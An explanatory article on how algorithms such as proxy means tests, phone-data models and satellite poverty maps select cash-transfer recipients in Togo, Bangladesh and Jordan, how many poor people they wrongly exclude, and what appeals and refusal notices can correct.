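# Appeals for people wrongly excluded when algorithms decide who gets aid

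## How algorithms choose aid recipients, and what an appeal can ask for

A cash transfer programme pays money directly to people, usually because they are poor or because a drought, war or epidemic has taken away their income. Governments run most of these programmes and charities run some. Few programmes pay everybody, and in many countries an algorithm now chooses the recipients by applying a formula to survey answers, modelling how people use their phones, or comparing government databases. All of these methods leave out some of the people the programme is meant to help. How much an appeal can do to fix this depends a lot on how the person came to be refused.

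Aid programmes usually select recipients because they don't have enough money to help everyone adequately. Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc (2024), in *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce*, describe how Togo, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo had to choose during the COVID-19 pandemic between paying everyone an amount too small to matter much to anyone and paying a larger amount to poor people only. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, give figures for Togo, where they had designed the selection. The rural part of the country's emergency programme had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, enough to pay each of them $26 or to pay the poorest 29% about $89 each.

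Their case for the larger payment rests on an explicit assumption about what money is worth. They measure total welfare as

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

where yᵢ is what person i consumes, bᵢ is the benefit that person receives, and ρ sets how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. With ρ at 3, their choice, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. On that assumption every selection method they simulated beat an equal payment to all, provided the number of recipients was well chosen. The formula counts consumption and nothing else, though. Development Pathways, a consultancy critical of poverty targeting, also counts against the usual method its high error rates, the risk of tension within communities and the question of whether it violates human rights.

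### Four methods

Governments in rich countries can usually look up a person's income. Where most people farm for themselves or trade informally, there are no such income records, and other sources are often out of date. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, last held a census in 1984.

The standard substitute is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed traits such as roof, livestock and family size. Statisticians take a survey that measured what some thousands of households consume, and work out which traits go with low consumption and how much weight each should carry. After that, an interviewer needs only the traits. Aiken and colleagues built one for Togo from a 2018–2019 survey of 6,171 households. In outline:

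estimated consumption (as a logarithm) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

The x's are twelve facts about a household's assets and members, and the w's are fixed weights. This formula accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption, which is typical of such formulas, so it will misestimate some families' consumption by a wide margin even when every answer is correct. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

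A phone-data model also estimates poverty from indirect signs, but it uses phone records instead of household features such as the roof. In September 2020 interviewers in Togo completed usable phone surveys with 8,915 subscribers, and the researchers matched the answers to records from the two phone companies. The records showed when and from which tower people called, how much data they used and what they moved by mobile money, but not what anyone said. From these the researchers computed roughly a thousand measures for each subscriber. They then used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, to find the combinations associated with poverty. The model scored every subscriber in the country, about 5.7 million, nearly all of whom had not been interviewed. Where a person made calls strongly affected the score, as did calling at night. Since a phone interview was too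 short to measure consumption, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the estimate from the proxy means test, so any systematic error in that test carried over to the phone model.

Aid programmes can use phone records to choose recipients without a trained model. Okamura and colleagues describe a programme in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, in which a phone company excluded customers by simple criteria, such as owning a smartphone, spending more than $5 a month or calling abroad. The remaining customers could apply on a first-come, first-served basis.

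A satellite poverty map scores places rather than people. An algorithm learns which image features, such as metal roofs and good roads, go with wealth in areas that a survey has covered, then estimates wealth everywhere else. In Togo, it made estimates for squares 2.4 kilometres on a side. Aiken and colleagues say the training surveys came from neighbouring countries, while Okamura and colleagues say they came from Togo. Districts are ranked by the population-weighted average of their squares. A district with a few rich households and many poor ones can therefore appear well off.

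The automated database check compares an applicant's identity number with existing records and refuses anyone who appears on a disqualifying list or is missing from a required one. It does not estimate how poor the applicant is. Bangladesh's pandemic transfer used the national ID to exclude civil servants, pensioners, people already on another programme and people with large holdings of savings certificates. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant works similarly.

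The phone-data model and the satellite map are trained models, while the database check and the Kinshasa filter are fixed rules. The proxy means test's weights come from data, but once set they are a short list that a clerk could apply by hand, so it makes most sense to treat the test as a fixed formula. Evidence on appeals has to draw on both kinds of system. Fixed systems decide far more cases. Phone-data targeting had reached trials in only a handful of countries by September 2025, according to GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025). Someone disqualified by an outdated database entry is also in much the same position as someone with a bad model score, because no official looked at either of them before the decision was made. However, an agency can name the database entry that caused a refusal, but it can't reduce a thousand phone measures passed through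 many decision trees to a reason anybody could rebut.

### Novissi, step by step

Togo's government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) in April 2020, a week after declaring a health emergency. It had no register of poor households, but it did have a recently updated voter registry with the home and occupation of 3.6 million adults. In the first phase, the programme checked applicants against this registry and paid those who had registered to vote in a locked-down area and listed an informal occupation. Debenedetti (2021), in *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*, reports 3.9 million attempted registrations on the opening day, enough to crash the platform.

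The programme began using trained models that November, when the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, extended it to the countryside. The government used the satellite map to choose the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and added another 100 later. About 580,000 citizens lived in the first 100, and there was enough money for roughly 57,000 of them, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*. The researchers then listed the phone numbers of subscribers whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. They gave the government the list but not the scores.

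People still had to register. Radio spots, posters and text messages told them to dial \*855#, which worked on any handset, including a borrowed one. They then had to enter the 19-digit number on their voter card, a security code that appears only on the card, and their surname, and consent to the use of their personal data. A text message confirmed the registration and included the line, "We will contact you if you are eligible."

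The system behind the menu compared the voter card with the registry and the phone number with the predictions, according to Raftree's *Data Responsibility and Digital Remote Targeting During COVID-19*. It paid successful applicants immediately by mobile money, an account tied to a phone number. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. People without a mobile money account got one automatically, and the phone companies agreed to have an agent who could pay out cash within five kilometres of each recipient.

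A poor person could drop out almost anywhere along this chain. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many got past each point:

| What a person needed | Share who had it or managed it |
|---|---|
| A voter card | 83–98% of adults |
| A SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% |
| An outgoing call or text between March and September 2020 | 72–97% of registrants |
| To hear of the programme and try to register | 35–46% |
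| To get through the menu | 72% of those who tried, after four attempts on average |
| A low enough score, for someone truly among the poorest 29% | 47% |

The groups overlap, so multiplying the rows together would give a misleading result. Still, only the last row measures the trained model's mistakes, and the row with the lowest share is about people who never tried. Phone ownership also differs by gender. In rural areas in 2018–2019, 71% of men had a phone, compared with 33% of women.

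People without phones could buy a SIM card, which costs far less than a handset, and register on a neighbour's phone, but the call-history requirement made this remedy less effective. The researchers had scored only numbers already in use by September, so a card bought in November to register had no score. About 27% of registrations matched no call record, probably because the cards were new or rarely used.

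The table also omits people excluded because of where they live. It covers only the chosen cantons, so it does not count a destitute family in the next canton up the ranking.

Applicants also could not easily tell why they had received no money. Someone who registered and heard nothing might have had a voter card from the wrong canton, a phone number without a score, or a score above the cutoff. They might also have been eligible, because the researchers put 21,410 eligible people in a comparison group to study the programme's effects. This group received the money as a lump sum from June 2021 and did not know beforehand that it was coming.

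### Errors, cutoffs and appeals

Suppose 1,000 people register for a programme that is intended for the poorest 290 and has money for 290. At the rate in the table's last row, it pays 136 of the poorest 290 and misses 154. The *exclusion error* is the share of intended recipients whom the selection leaves out, here 154 of 290, or 53%. The *inclusion error* is the share of people paid who were not intended recipients. It is also 53%, because each missed person's place went to someone better off. The two rates always match when the number of places equals the number of intended recipients.

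The *cutoff* is the score at which eligibility stops. In rural Novissi it was $1.25 a day, set by the budget. In the 2020 phone survey, 53% of people fell below the extreme poverty line of $1.43 a day, but the money reached only 29%, so even a perfect model would have turned away many people in extreme poverty. By the definition above, their exclusion is not an error. It could count as one if a programme's intention is what it announced rather than what it could pay for, and published error rates differ partly because studies interpret intention differently.

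An *appeal* is a request that the agency change a particular decision about a person. A *grievance mechanism* is a programme's channel for complaints of every kind, such as a hotline that takes calls about missing payments and rude staff as well as refusals. *Recourse* is any route by which a wrongly excluded person gets the decision corrected, including an appeal, a court order or a recheck that the agency starts itself. (Machine-learning researchers use *algorithmic recourse* to mean the changes a person could make to get a different output from a model, such as making fewer calls abroad.) *Contestability* is the degree to which affected people can challenge a decision with a real chance of changing it. It is much higher when a reviewer can order payment than when a hotline only logs complaints.

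Novissi took grievances through a 24-hour call centre and through hotlines that Raftree says were open to people the programme had not selected. Neither the government nor GiveDirectly held the scores, so the person answering could presumably say little more than whether a number was on the list. Even without an appeal, the programme could raise the cutoff as donations came in and pay people it had at first passed over. GiveDirectly also argued that people the model did not classify as in need should then have another way to enrol, such as through a community organisation.

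### What an appellant can claim

A person who contests a refusal may be claiming that their data are wrong, that the formula misjudges them, or that the rule is unfair. Each claim needs different evidence and often a different person to decide it.

The easiest claim to picture is that the data are wrong. The voter registry may still list a woman's city address after she has moved back to her village, or a man's entry may show a salaried job he has since lost. A document can prove the error, and any clerk with permission to correct the record and repeat the check can fix it. This claim can arise under both fixed rules and trained models, but phone data make it less clear-cut. If three relatives share a SIM card, the call record is accurate for the card but wrong for each of them.

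An applicant who claims that the formula misjudges them accepts that every entry is correct. The family does own the motorcycle, but the father who used to earn a living with it is now too ill to ride. Since there is no record to correct, somebody has to look at how the household lives and have the authority to override the score. Any formula that explains half the variation in consumption will regularly produce cases like this, and a crisis adds more. Okamura and colleagues note that Novissi's model selected people whose phone use resembled that of the poor before the pandemic, so it was poorly suited to finding people the pandemic had made poor. Under a proxy means test the family can at least point to the motorcycle, but under the phone model they would have to argue from their circumstances alone.

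A person may object that the rule itself is unfair even when their data and score are correct. Their canton may have ranked just outside the cutoff, they may have no voter card, or they may consume $1.30 a day, which is above the limit. A caseworker who granted such an objection would be changing the programme's rules for one applicant, so ministers, legislators or judges should decide it. These objections can succeed, sometimes before anyone appeals. Nigeria's government had a satellite poverty map much like Togo's but decided not to use it to select areas because it feared that people would see favouritism.

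## Measuring who is wrongly left out, and why

An agency can count the people it refused, but it can't tell how many of them were poor. It uses a formula because its files don't contain that information. To find out, somebody has to measure a sample of households more carefully than the programme did and see where the results differ.

### Checking a selection against a survey

The careful measurement is usually a consumption survey. Interviewers ask what a household has consumed, item by item, and statisticians add up the value and divide it among the members. In Togo's 2018–2019 survey, each interview took about three hours and covered more than 200 items, which would be too expensive to repeat for every applicant. The interviewers also record whatever the selection method needs, such as the roof material or a phone number, so that researchers can apply the method to the surveyed households.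 *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) describes the usual procedure. If a programme has places for 20% of households, researchers mark the 20% with the lowest scores as selected, then calculate what share of the 20% with the lowest consumption was not selected.

Aiken and colleagues had to do this twice for Togo, because neither of their surveys was enough alone. The 2020 phone survey covered the rural cantons but had no consumption figures, so they treated the proxy means test's estimate as the truth. The 2018–2019 survey measured consumption but reached few households in those cantons, so they used it to simulate a nationwide programme that never ran. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, later made a fuller comparison in Bangladesh. These are the exclusion errors from all three exercises,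 with a lottery for comparison:

| Programme and benchmark | Lottery | Phone-data model | Paying the poorest areas | Community meeting | Proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Togo, poorest 29% by proxy means test | 70% | 53% | 61–67% | – | (the benchmark) |
| All Togo, simulated, poorest 29% by consumption | 71% | 50% | 52–55% | – | 37% |
| Southern Bangladesh, poorest 21% by consumption | 79% | 68% | 76% | 74% | 48% |

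In Togo, the phone-data model cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21% in relative terms compared with the geographic options. Compared with paying people in the poorest cantons, errors fell from 67% to 53% in the rural programme (a 21% cut) and from 52% to 50% in the nationwide simulation (a 4% cut). Paying only farm workers, an option the government had not considered, would have done slightly better nationwide, at 48%. A proxy means test would have done much better, at 37%, but Togo had no household register in 2020 on which to run one. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* reports the same figures for the test and the phone model.

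The Togo figures are probably too low. The rural 53% counts disagreements with a proxy means test that is wrong about many families. When the researchers built a version of the test for rural areas only, it explained 17% of the variation in rural consumption. When they re-scored the nationwide simulation against the proxy means test instead of consumption, every method looked more accurate. Both analyses also left out people without phones, who tend to be poorer. In the 2018–2019 survey, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, against $2.56 for those that did. The 37% is probably too low as well, because the researchers built and tested that formula on the same survey, so it had no time to go out of date. They treat its performance as an upper bound for a real one.

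The Bangladesh study, conducted in 2023, avoided some of these problems. It covered three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, where GiveDirectly and the government were preparing to pay the poorest 21% of households. The team listed about 106,000 households, measured the consumption of 5,006 of them, and obtained phone records from all four operators for those who consented. In 180 neighbourhoods, groups of 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest fifth. The researchers trained the phone model and the proxy means test on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Households without a usable phone record, about 6% of the sample, were ranked last for aid.

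The phone model found 32% of the poorest 21%, the community meetings 26% and the proxy means test 52%. Even the proxy means test missed nearly half, and the researchers think a real one would do slightly worse, since theirs could use traits that people might easily hide. GiveDirectly wrote in its summary of the pilot that phone data "matched survey-based methods", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The phone model also looks much weaker here than it did in Togo. The researchers offer two reasons: Cox's Bazar is a small area where households differ less from one another, and the Togo analysis dropped households with no phone record.

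When interviewers asked households to rate their own standing, the ratings tracked consumption more closely (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 means identical order) than the phone model's scores (0.23) or the community meetings' rankings (0.15) did. This matters for appeals because people seem to know something about their own poverty that these methods miss. But no money depended on the answers, and the researchers doubt that people would rate themselves honestly if it did.

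GiveDirectly has published less about Malawi. It reports accuracy there only as part of a range pooled with Togo and Bangladesh, and it uses a different measure, the AUC. The AUC summarises how well a method ranks households across all possible cutoffs, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Phone data scored 0.61–0.72 across the three countries, and proxy means tests scored 0.78–0.85. These figures can't be converted into a number of Malawian families left out. The Malawi programme found 35% of its recipients through phone data and enrolled the other 65% in person.

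### Why published error rates differ so much

Critics of poverty targeting cite far higher figures. In *Hit and Miss*, a Development Pathways paper, Kidd and Athias (2020) used national household surveys to examine 42 schemes in 25 countries. None of the schemes used a phone-data model. Because these were real schemes, the results include errors in implementation as well as weaknesses in the targeting method. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which mostly trusts applicants to declare their income, performed best among the schemes aimed at the poorest but still excluded 44% of its intended recipients. Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro, which uses a proxy means test, excluded 96%, and Rwanda's Vision 2020 Umurenge Programme, which relies on community selection, excluded 97%. Of 25 programmes or registries that covered less than a quarter of their target category, 12 had exclusion errors above 70%.

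Kidd and Athias assumed that each scheme was meant to reach as many households as it actually paid, so a scheme that paid 20% of households was meant for the poorest 20%. Small schemes still come out badly on this measure, even though it doesn't count poor people they had no money to cover as errors. A lottery that pays 5% of households will miss about 95% of the poorest 5%, while a lottery that pays half of all households will miss only about half of the poorest half. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared their results with three earlier studies and found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the share of households covered. Kidd and Athias found the same pattern and attribute part of the worst results to low coverage. A scheme with a 97% error reached almost none of the people it was meant for, but that figure doesn't show how much better another method would have done with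 the same number of places.

The lottery column in the table above allows a rough correction. In the nationwide Togo simulation, the phone model closed 30% of the gap between a lottery and a perfect selection, and the proxy means test closed 48%. In Bangladesh, the phone model closed 14% and the proxy means test 39%. On this scale, the proxy means tests in the two countries look fairly similar, and the phone model's weakness in Bangladesh is clearer than in the raw errors.

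Supporters of targeting often prefer to measure the share of recipients who are fairly poor. Kidd and Athias show how many excluded people this measure can hide. The World Bank reported that 70% of recipients of Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan were in the poorest 40% of the population. Another study found that the programme excluded 93% of its target group, the poorest 5%. Both figures can be true because a small programme can pay mostly poor people and still miss nearly all of the poorest.

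Critics' figures can also be misleading. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017), a paper for the International Labour Organization, simulated a proxy means test in Rwanda that selected 20% of households. Three-quarters of those selected were in the poorest 40%. The authors concede that this moderately favours the poor, but object that 63% of the poorest 40% got nothing. With places for only 20% of households, even a perfect selection would have left out half of the poorest 40%, so the formula's mistakes account for about 13 of the 63 points and the budget for the rest.

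Errors in the survey itself also affect the results. People forget what they bought, and a survey that asks them to recall it gives different totals from one that asks them to keep a diary. If the survey overstates a poor family's consumption, a programme that correctly selected the family will appear to have made a mistake. Such noise makes every method look worse, including a perfect one, while testing a formula on the survey that produced it makes the formula look better. Nobody knows how the two effects balance out, and Kidd and colleagues say that the survey's share of the measured error is unknown.

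The choice of benchmark can matter more than the noise. Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance, one of the more accurate proxy means tests, missed about 50% of its intended recipients when Kidd and colleagues ranked households by consumption and 66% when they ranked them by income. The benchmark also matters for poverty maps. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested maps built to reproduce an index of household assets. Ranking places by the index itself selected only 17 of the 25 local divisions selected by a consumption-based poverty rate, so a map that reproduced the index perfectly could still miss poor places. Some apparent errors may also be disagreements about who needs help. In Bangladesh, the community meetings were more likely than the other two methods to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because neighbours knew of troubles that don't show up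 in consumption.

The two camps report similar error rates but disagree about the remedy. Aiken puts typical errors at 35–55% when a proxy means test or a community selects the poorest 20% of a country, and Kidd and colleagues' simulations give about 50% at the same coverage. Kidd and Athias want universal pensions and child benefits, whose exclusion errors were all below 10% in their data, and they accept that these cost more. Programmes that stay narrow can reasonably assume that about half of their intended recipients will be missing from the list.

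### Five causes, and which of them an appeal can reach

The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) jointly select refugees for aid in several countries. *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) divides wrongful exclusions into two kinds. An *implementation error* occurs when a household meets the eligibility criteria but gets too little aid or none. A *design error* occurs when a household needs aid but doesn't meet the criteria. Most appeals can fix only implementation errors, because the reviewer corrects the household's record and applies the same criteria again. The two agencies want appeals to address both kinds of error, but the brief reports no joint appeals process that reassesses ineligible households at home with broader questions.

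Some people are left out before any decision is made, because they have no phone or never register. In rural Togo, according to *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, more than half of the people surveyed did not apply or could not complete the registration, while the model excluded only 19%. That survey reached people by phone, so the true share excluded before the model ran was larger. In-person surveys also miss people. Kidd and colleagues report that interviewers for Pakistan's proxy means test reached 85% of households, and that in Mexico's cities about a quarter of eligible households had not heard of the Progresa programme. Appeals do little about these implementation errors, because someone who was never refused has no decision to contest. Keeping registration open helps, preferably with a way to register without a phone.

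Phone ownership matters more in some countries than in others. In the Bangladesh survey, only 4% of households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest on average. But GiveDirectly warns that ownership there is lowest among women, disabled people and the very poorest, and the person who needs to register may not be the one who has the household's phone.

Some people are wrongly excluded because interviewers fill in forms badly, hurry, or question whoever is at home. A check of Indonesia's 2011 proxy means test survey found that 14.7% of entries were wrong, and more than 37% in one area. Appeals can correct this kind of error most easily, but correcting a minor entry, such as whether the household owns a radio, may not move the score across the cutoff. People also have no reason to report mistakes that helped them. In Cambodia, better-trained interviewers revisited households and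 found that local interviewers had made more than 90% of them look poorer than they were.

**Poor prediction.** The formula would make errors even with perfect data. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) tested prediction models in nine African countries on households that the models had not seen. The share of variation in consumption that ordinary regression explained ranged from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso, and was 40% in Malawi. A machine-learning method, XGBoost, did slightly better in four countries and slightly worse in five. In Bangladesh, a more elaborate model did no better than a simple one that used the same household traits, and adding phone data generally did not help. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to remove this kind of error without additional information from other sources.

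Kidd and colleagues describe a couple in Zambia, both over 80, who had virtually no income and cared for a disabled son of about 60. The proxy means test rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the house they had built when they were working, which had brick walls, a concrete floor and a tiled roof. Every entry on their form could have been correct, because the error was in the test's design. An appeal can correct this kind of error only if the reviewer may consider more than the score. In the Philippines' Pantawid programme, Kidd and colleagues say, poor people rejected by the test can only ask for a new interview, which will probably give the same result. They think agencies restrict appeals in this way because over half of the intended recipients could otherwise bring a valid claim, turning appeals into a second round of applications.

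Errors grow as data ages, even if nobody makes a new mistake. The Togo researchers tested this by using a model trained about 18 months earlier, and then by using old phone records as well. The share of the poorest people identified fell by 5–7 percentage points, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic selection. One in five of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so a programme using the older records could not have scored them.

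Proxy means tests usually go longer between updates. Aiken writes that most large government programmes aim to reassess households every two or three years but in practice collect new data every five to eight. Kidd and colleagues found that, of the households in Uganda that a test would have correctly selected in 2011, only 55% would still have been correct selections two years later. Some of that change is probably survey error, since imperfect measurements can differ even when a household's circumstances haven't changed. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites research in Burkina Faso in which both community choices and proxy means tests became less accurate over time, although the communities were better at anticipating who would be poor later.

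A household can use an appeal to report a birth, a death or the sale of its cattle, but it can't update the formula's weights. Those come from a consumption survey that in many countries is several years old, according to the World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years*. Researchers at the World Bank also found that models relying on housing, assets and education fail after a shock because those traits barely change when a family's welfare collapses. Someone who lost a job last month can update every answer on the form and get the same score. The stale-data problem is therefore partly an implementation error, when household records are out of date, and partly a design error, when the weights are.

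**Too few places.** Poor people who miss the cutoff because the budget is too small, as in rural Novissi, don't count as exclusion errors here, but they may still appeal. An appeal can add a recipient only if the agency has money in reserve. Otherwise, it can only move one family ahead of another.

No study has broken down the total wrongly excluded from a single programme by these causes. Kidd and colleagues can estimate the errors built into the formulas, but they found no robust evidence of how much fieldwork mistakes add. An agency that wants to know what its appeals could achieve would have to work out the breakdown itself.

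### How many errors do appeals correct?

In an invented example, a district has 100,000 households, of which 30,000 are poor. The programme has 30,000 places and scores every household. Its exclusion error is 50%, so 15,000 poor households are wrongly excluded and 15,000 better-off households have their places. The other 55,000 households are rightly excluded.

Of the 15,000 wrongly excluded households, 60% learn that the programme has turned them down, which makes 9,000. Of those, 30% appeal, or 2,700. Of those, 40% win, or 1,080. The *catch rate* is the share of all wrongly excluded households whose exclusion is corrected:

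catch rate = share who learn × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

catch rate = 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 7.2%

The appeals have reduced the exclusion error from 50% to 46.4%, assuming the agency funds the extra 1,080 households and doesn't remove anyone poor to make room.

Suppose 1,300 of the rightly excluded households also appeal, and all lose. The agency has now decided 4,000 appeals and granted 1,080. Its *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals that the appellant wins, is 27%.

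The overturn rate, 27% of challenged decisions, depends on how often valid appeals succeed and what share of appeals are valid. An official could read it as a sign that the process works, while a critic could read it as a sign that the original decisions were bad. Neither reading takes into account the 13,920 poor households that are still left out.

overturn rate = share of valid appeals that win × share of appeals that are valid

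overturn rate = 0.40 × (2,700 ÷ 4,000) = 27%

The only number the two rates have in common is the 40%. Everything else can change one without changing the other:

| Change to the example | Overturn rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 7.2% |
| Only a tenth as many households appeal, in both groups | 27% | 0.72% |
| Everyone learns of the refusal, and both groups appeal at the same rates as before | 27% | 12% |
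| 6,300 rightly excluded households appeal instead of 1,300 | 12% | 7.2% |
| No rightly excluded household appeals | 40% | 7.2% |
| Every valid appeal wins | 67.5% | 18% |

In the first three rows, the overturn rate stays at 27% while the catch rate varies more than sixteenfold. In the fourth row, many hopeless appeals make the process look much worse, although it helps the same number of poor families. In the last row, reviewers never reject a valid appeal, but 82% of the wrongly excluded households still get no correction because most of them never appealed.

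The agency can calculate the overturn rate from its case files. For the catch rate, it also needs the 15,000 figure, which means running a consumption survey or auditing a sample of the people it rejected. Without that figure, it can't tell whether a low number of appeals means that few people were wrongly excluded or that few wrongly excluded people knew they could complain.

The causes of wrongful exclusion also limit the share that appeals can correct. Suppose a quarter of the 15,000 exclusions come from wrong entries and the rest from a formula that misjudged households whose entries were correct. If reviewers may only correct entries and rerun the formula, the catch rate can't exceed 25%, even if every household learns of its refusal, appeals and gets a careful hearing.

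## Telling people they were left out, and why

A family can't appeal if it doesn't know it was excluded, and some selection methods produce no refusals. In a district-wide proxy means test, interviewers go house to house, the agency scores every household, and months later it pays the ones it selected. Because families don't apply, the agency has no applications to refuse, and a family it left out may hear of the programme only when its neighbours get money.

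In the rural phase of Novissi, people had to register, but those who weren't selected heard nothing after the text confirming their registration. Without a dated refusal, no appeal period could start, and people couldn't tell whether they had been rejected or their payment was late.

Giving people information about an aid programme can increase what they receive from it. Indonesia's Raskin programme sold subsidised rice to households on a government list of the poor, but village officials handled the sales, and listed households often got less rice than they should have, at a higher price. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in more than 550 villages. In a randomly chosen group of villages, listed households received a card by post with information about the programme, and they ended up with 26% more subsidy than listed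 households in the other villages. Unlisted households received no less than before, so the gain came from subsidy that had previously not reached households. Printing the official price on the card raised the subsidy by 21% compared with a card without it, and publicising the information in the village raised it by 16% compared with cards alone. The researchers think the cards helped people bargain with officials.

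The cards went only to households already on the list, so they did not help poor families that the formula had missed. They also relied on villagers bargaining with an official who could give in, and villagers have no such official when a system sends mobile money to a list of phone numbers.

### What a usable notice contains

To use a refusal, a person needs to know the decision, the data behind it, the reason, the deadline for challenging it and the route for doing so. An invented notice shows how little space that takes:

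> Your household does not qualify for this year's payment. Our records show that you have a motorcycle, a cement floor and three children. These entries gave you a score of 85, and we pay households that score below 75. If an entry is wrong or your situation has changed, you can ask for a review by 30 April at the district office or on the free helpline.

Suppose the formula gives every household 60 points, adds 25 for a motorcycle and 15 for a cement floor, and subtracts 5 for each child. This family scores 60 + 25 + 15 − 15 = 85. If their floor is really packed earth, their true score is 70, and they should have qualified. The list of entries lets them see the mistake immediately. With only the score and the cutoff, they would know they had missed by more than ten points but not why.

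After a database check, the notice should also name the office that holds the disqualifying record, because the agency that pays the aid usually can't correct it. A phone-data model is harder to deal with because no family can check a thousand measures of phone use, but a notice could state which phone number the agency scored and which months of records it used. That would be enough to show a family that the agency had scored a new SIM card, a shared one or somebody else's number.

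### Jordan's Takaful

Takaful, a monthly cash transfer that Jordan launched in May 2019 with World Bank financing, takes applications and refuses some of them. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The National Aid Fund, which runs the program, first checks applicants against a registry that combines records from 37 government agencies, and removes those who fail basic conditions such as citizenship. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators and pays the poorest first until the places run out. Each selected household gets 40 to 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). *Automated Neglect* (2023), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes the system in detail.

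The Fund told the group how some of the indicators affect eligibility. A household is more likely to qualify if a woman heads it, if a member is chronically ill or if it lives in a tent. The Fund disqualifies a household if its car is under five years old, or if its business is valued at 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or above. Owning an older car or livestock, or using more water and electricity, makes it less likely to qualify. The Fund refused to release the full list of indicators or their weights, saying that they were for internal purposes and "constantly changing". Applicants who miss the cutoff learn by text message or through an online portal that they are "not among the poorest".

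It is unclear whether the formula is a trained model. The government describes weighted indicators that sort poor households into ten layers of a hundred steps each. Two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute read that description for Human Rights Watch and couldn't tell what kind of algorithm it described. One of them, Alex Hanna, asked whether people had assigned the weights or the system had learned them.

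Human Rights Watch could not run the formula. Its findings come from 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people who had applied for Takaful, and from 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups. It also questioned the Fund and the World Bank and studied the Bank's documents. This evidence can show what the indicators miss and what applicants know, but not how often the ranking is wrong. Several people thought they had been denied the money because of a car or a shop, but neither they nor the researchers could confirm it.

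Some of the problems can be identified without guessing at the formula's weights. Applicants told the group that the online form rejected them if their expenses exceeded their income. The Fund said it allowed a gap of about 20%, a limit it had set because many people were declaring high expenses and no income. Ten applicants said they had altered their figures to get through. One of them, a laid-off pharmacist's assistant whom the report calls Ibrahim, entered an income of 300 dinars that he didn't have. The Fund uses the declared income whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate, so it may have ranked him on income he had invented to get past its form. A notice listing the data behind his ranking would have shown him whether it included the 300 dinars.

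The formula also counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children. A woman the report calls Fatima, who had four children with her Egyptian husband, was therefore counted as living alone. The Fund refused her three times. She suspected her marriage was the reason but had no way to find out, and when she appealed online, the Fund upheld its decision without explaining it.

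The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and attributed them to tighter eligibility rules. Human Rights Watch calculated that if all 107 employees assigned to Takaful had worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle 934. The Fund reported a response rate of 98%, but a response can be as brief as Fatima's, and Human Rights Watch doesn't say how many appeals succeeded. Many more people may have had grounds to complain. In a 2020 survey of applicants, 75% didn't know they could complain about the registration process.

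The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan, and that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people. The Bank was helping the Fund refine the formula, and said the Fund was looking for ways to warn people before their payments stopped. The Bank later reported in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) that the Fund was supporting 220,000 households in 2023 and had covered an estimated 62% of the poor in 2021, which left out 38%. Human Rights Watch had cited a much lower estimate from the International Labour Organization, that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of the officially poor.

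The two accounts conflict more directly on notices. In an undated fact sheet with figures up to 2023, the World Bank says that applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion, and that the Fund checks and corrects their data if they complain. The fact sheet may describe a newer portal than the one the interviewees used. Both accounts could also be true if the portal shows a score built from secret weights and gives "not among the poorest" as the reason. Either way, the complaints process the Bank describes corrects wrong data, so it doesn't help a family whose data are correct but whose old car is wrongly counted as a sign of wealth. The complaints system is changing again. In January 2026, Ammon News reported in *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* that work had begun on transitional arrangements for it.

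### "You would have qualified if…"

Computer scientists have a standard way to explain a decision without publishing the model behind it, called a *counterfactual explanation*. It describes a small change to a person's data that would have produced a different result. Software can find that change by altering the inputs until the output changes, so the method works even on a model that nobody can interpret.

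In the invented example above, the family with 85 points would have qualified without the motorcycle (60 points), without the cement floor (70), or with three more children (70). An agency that sends the family only one of these counterfactuals has to choose which.

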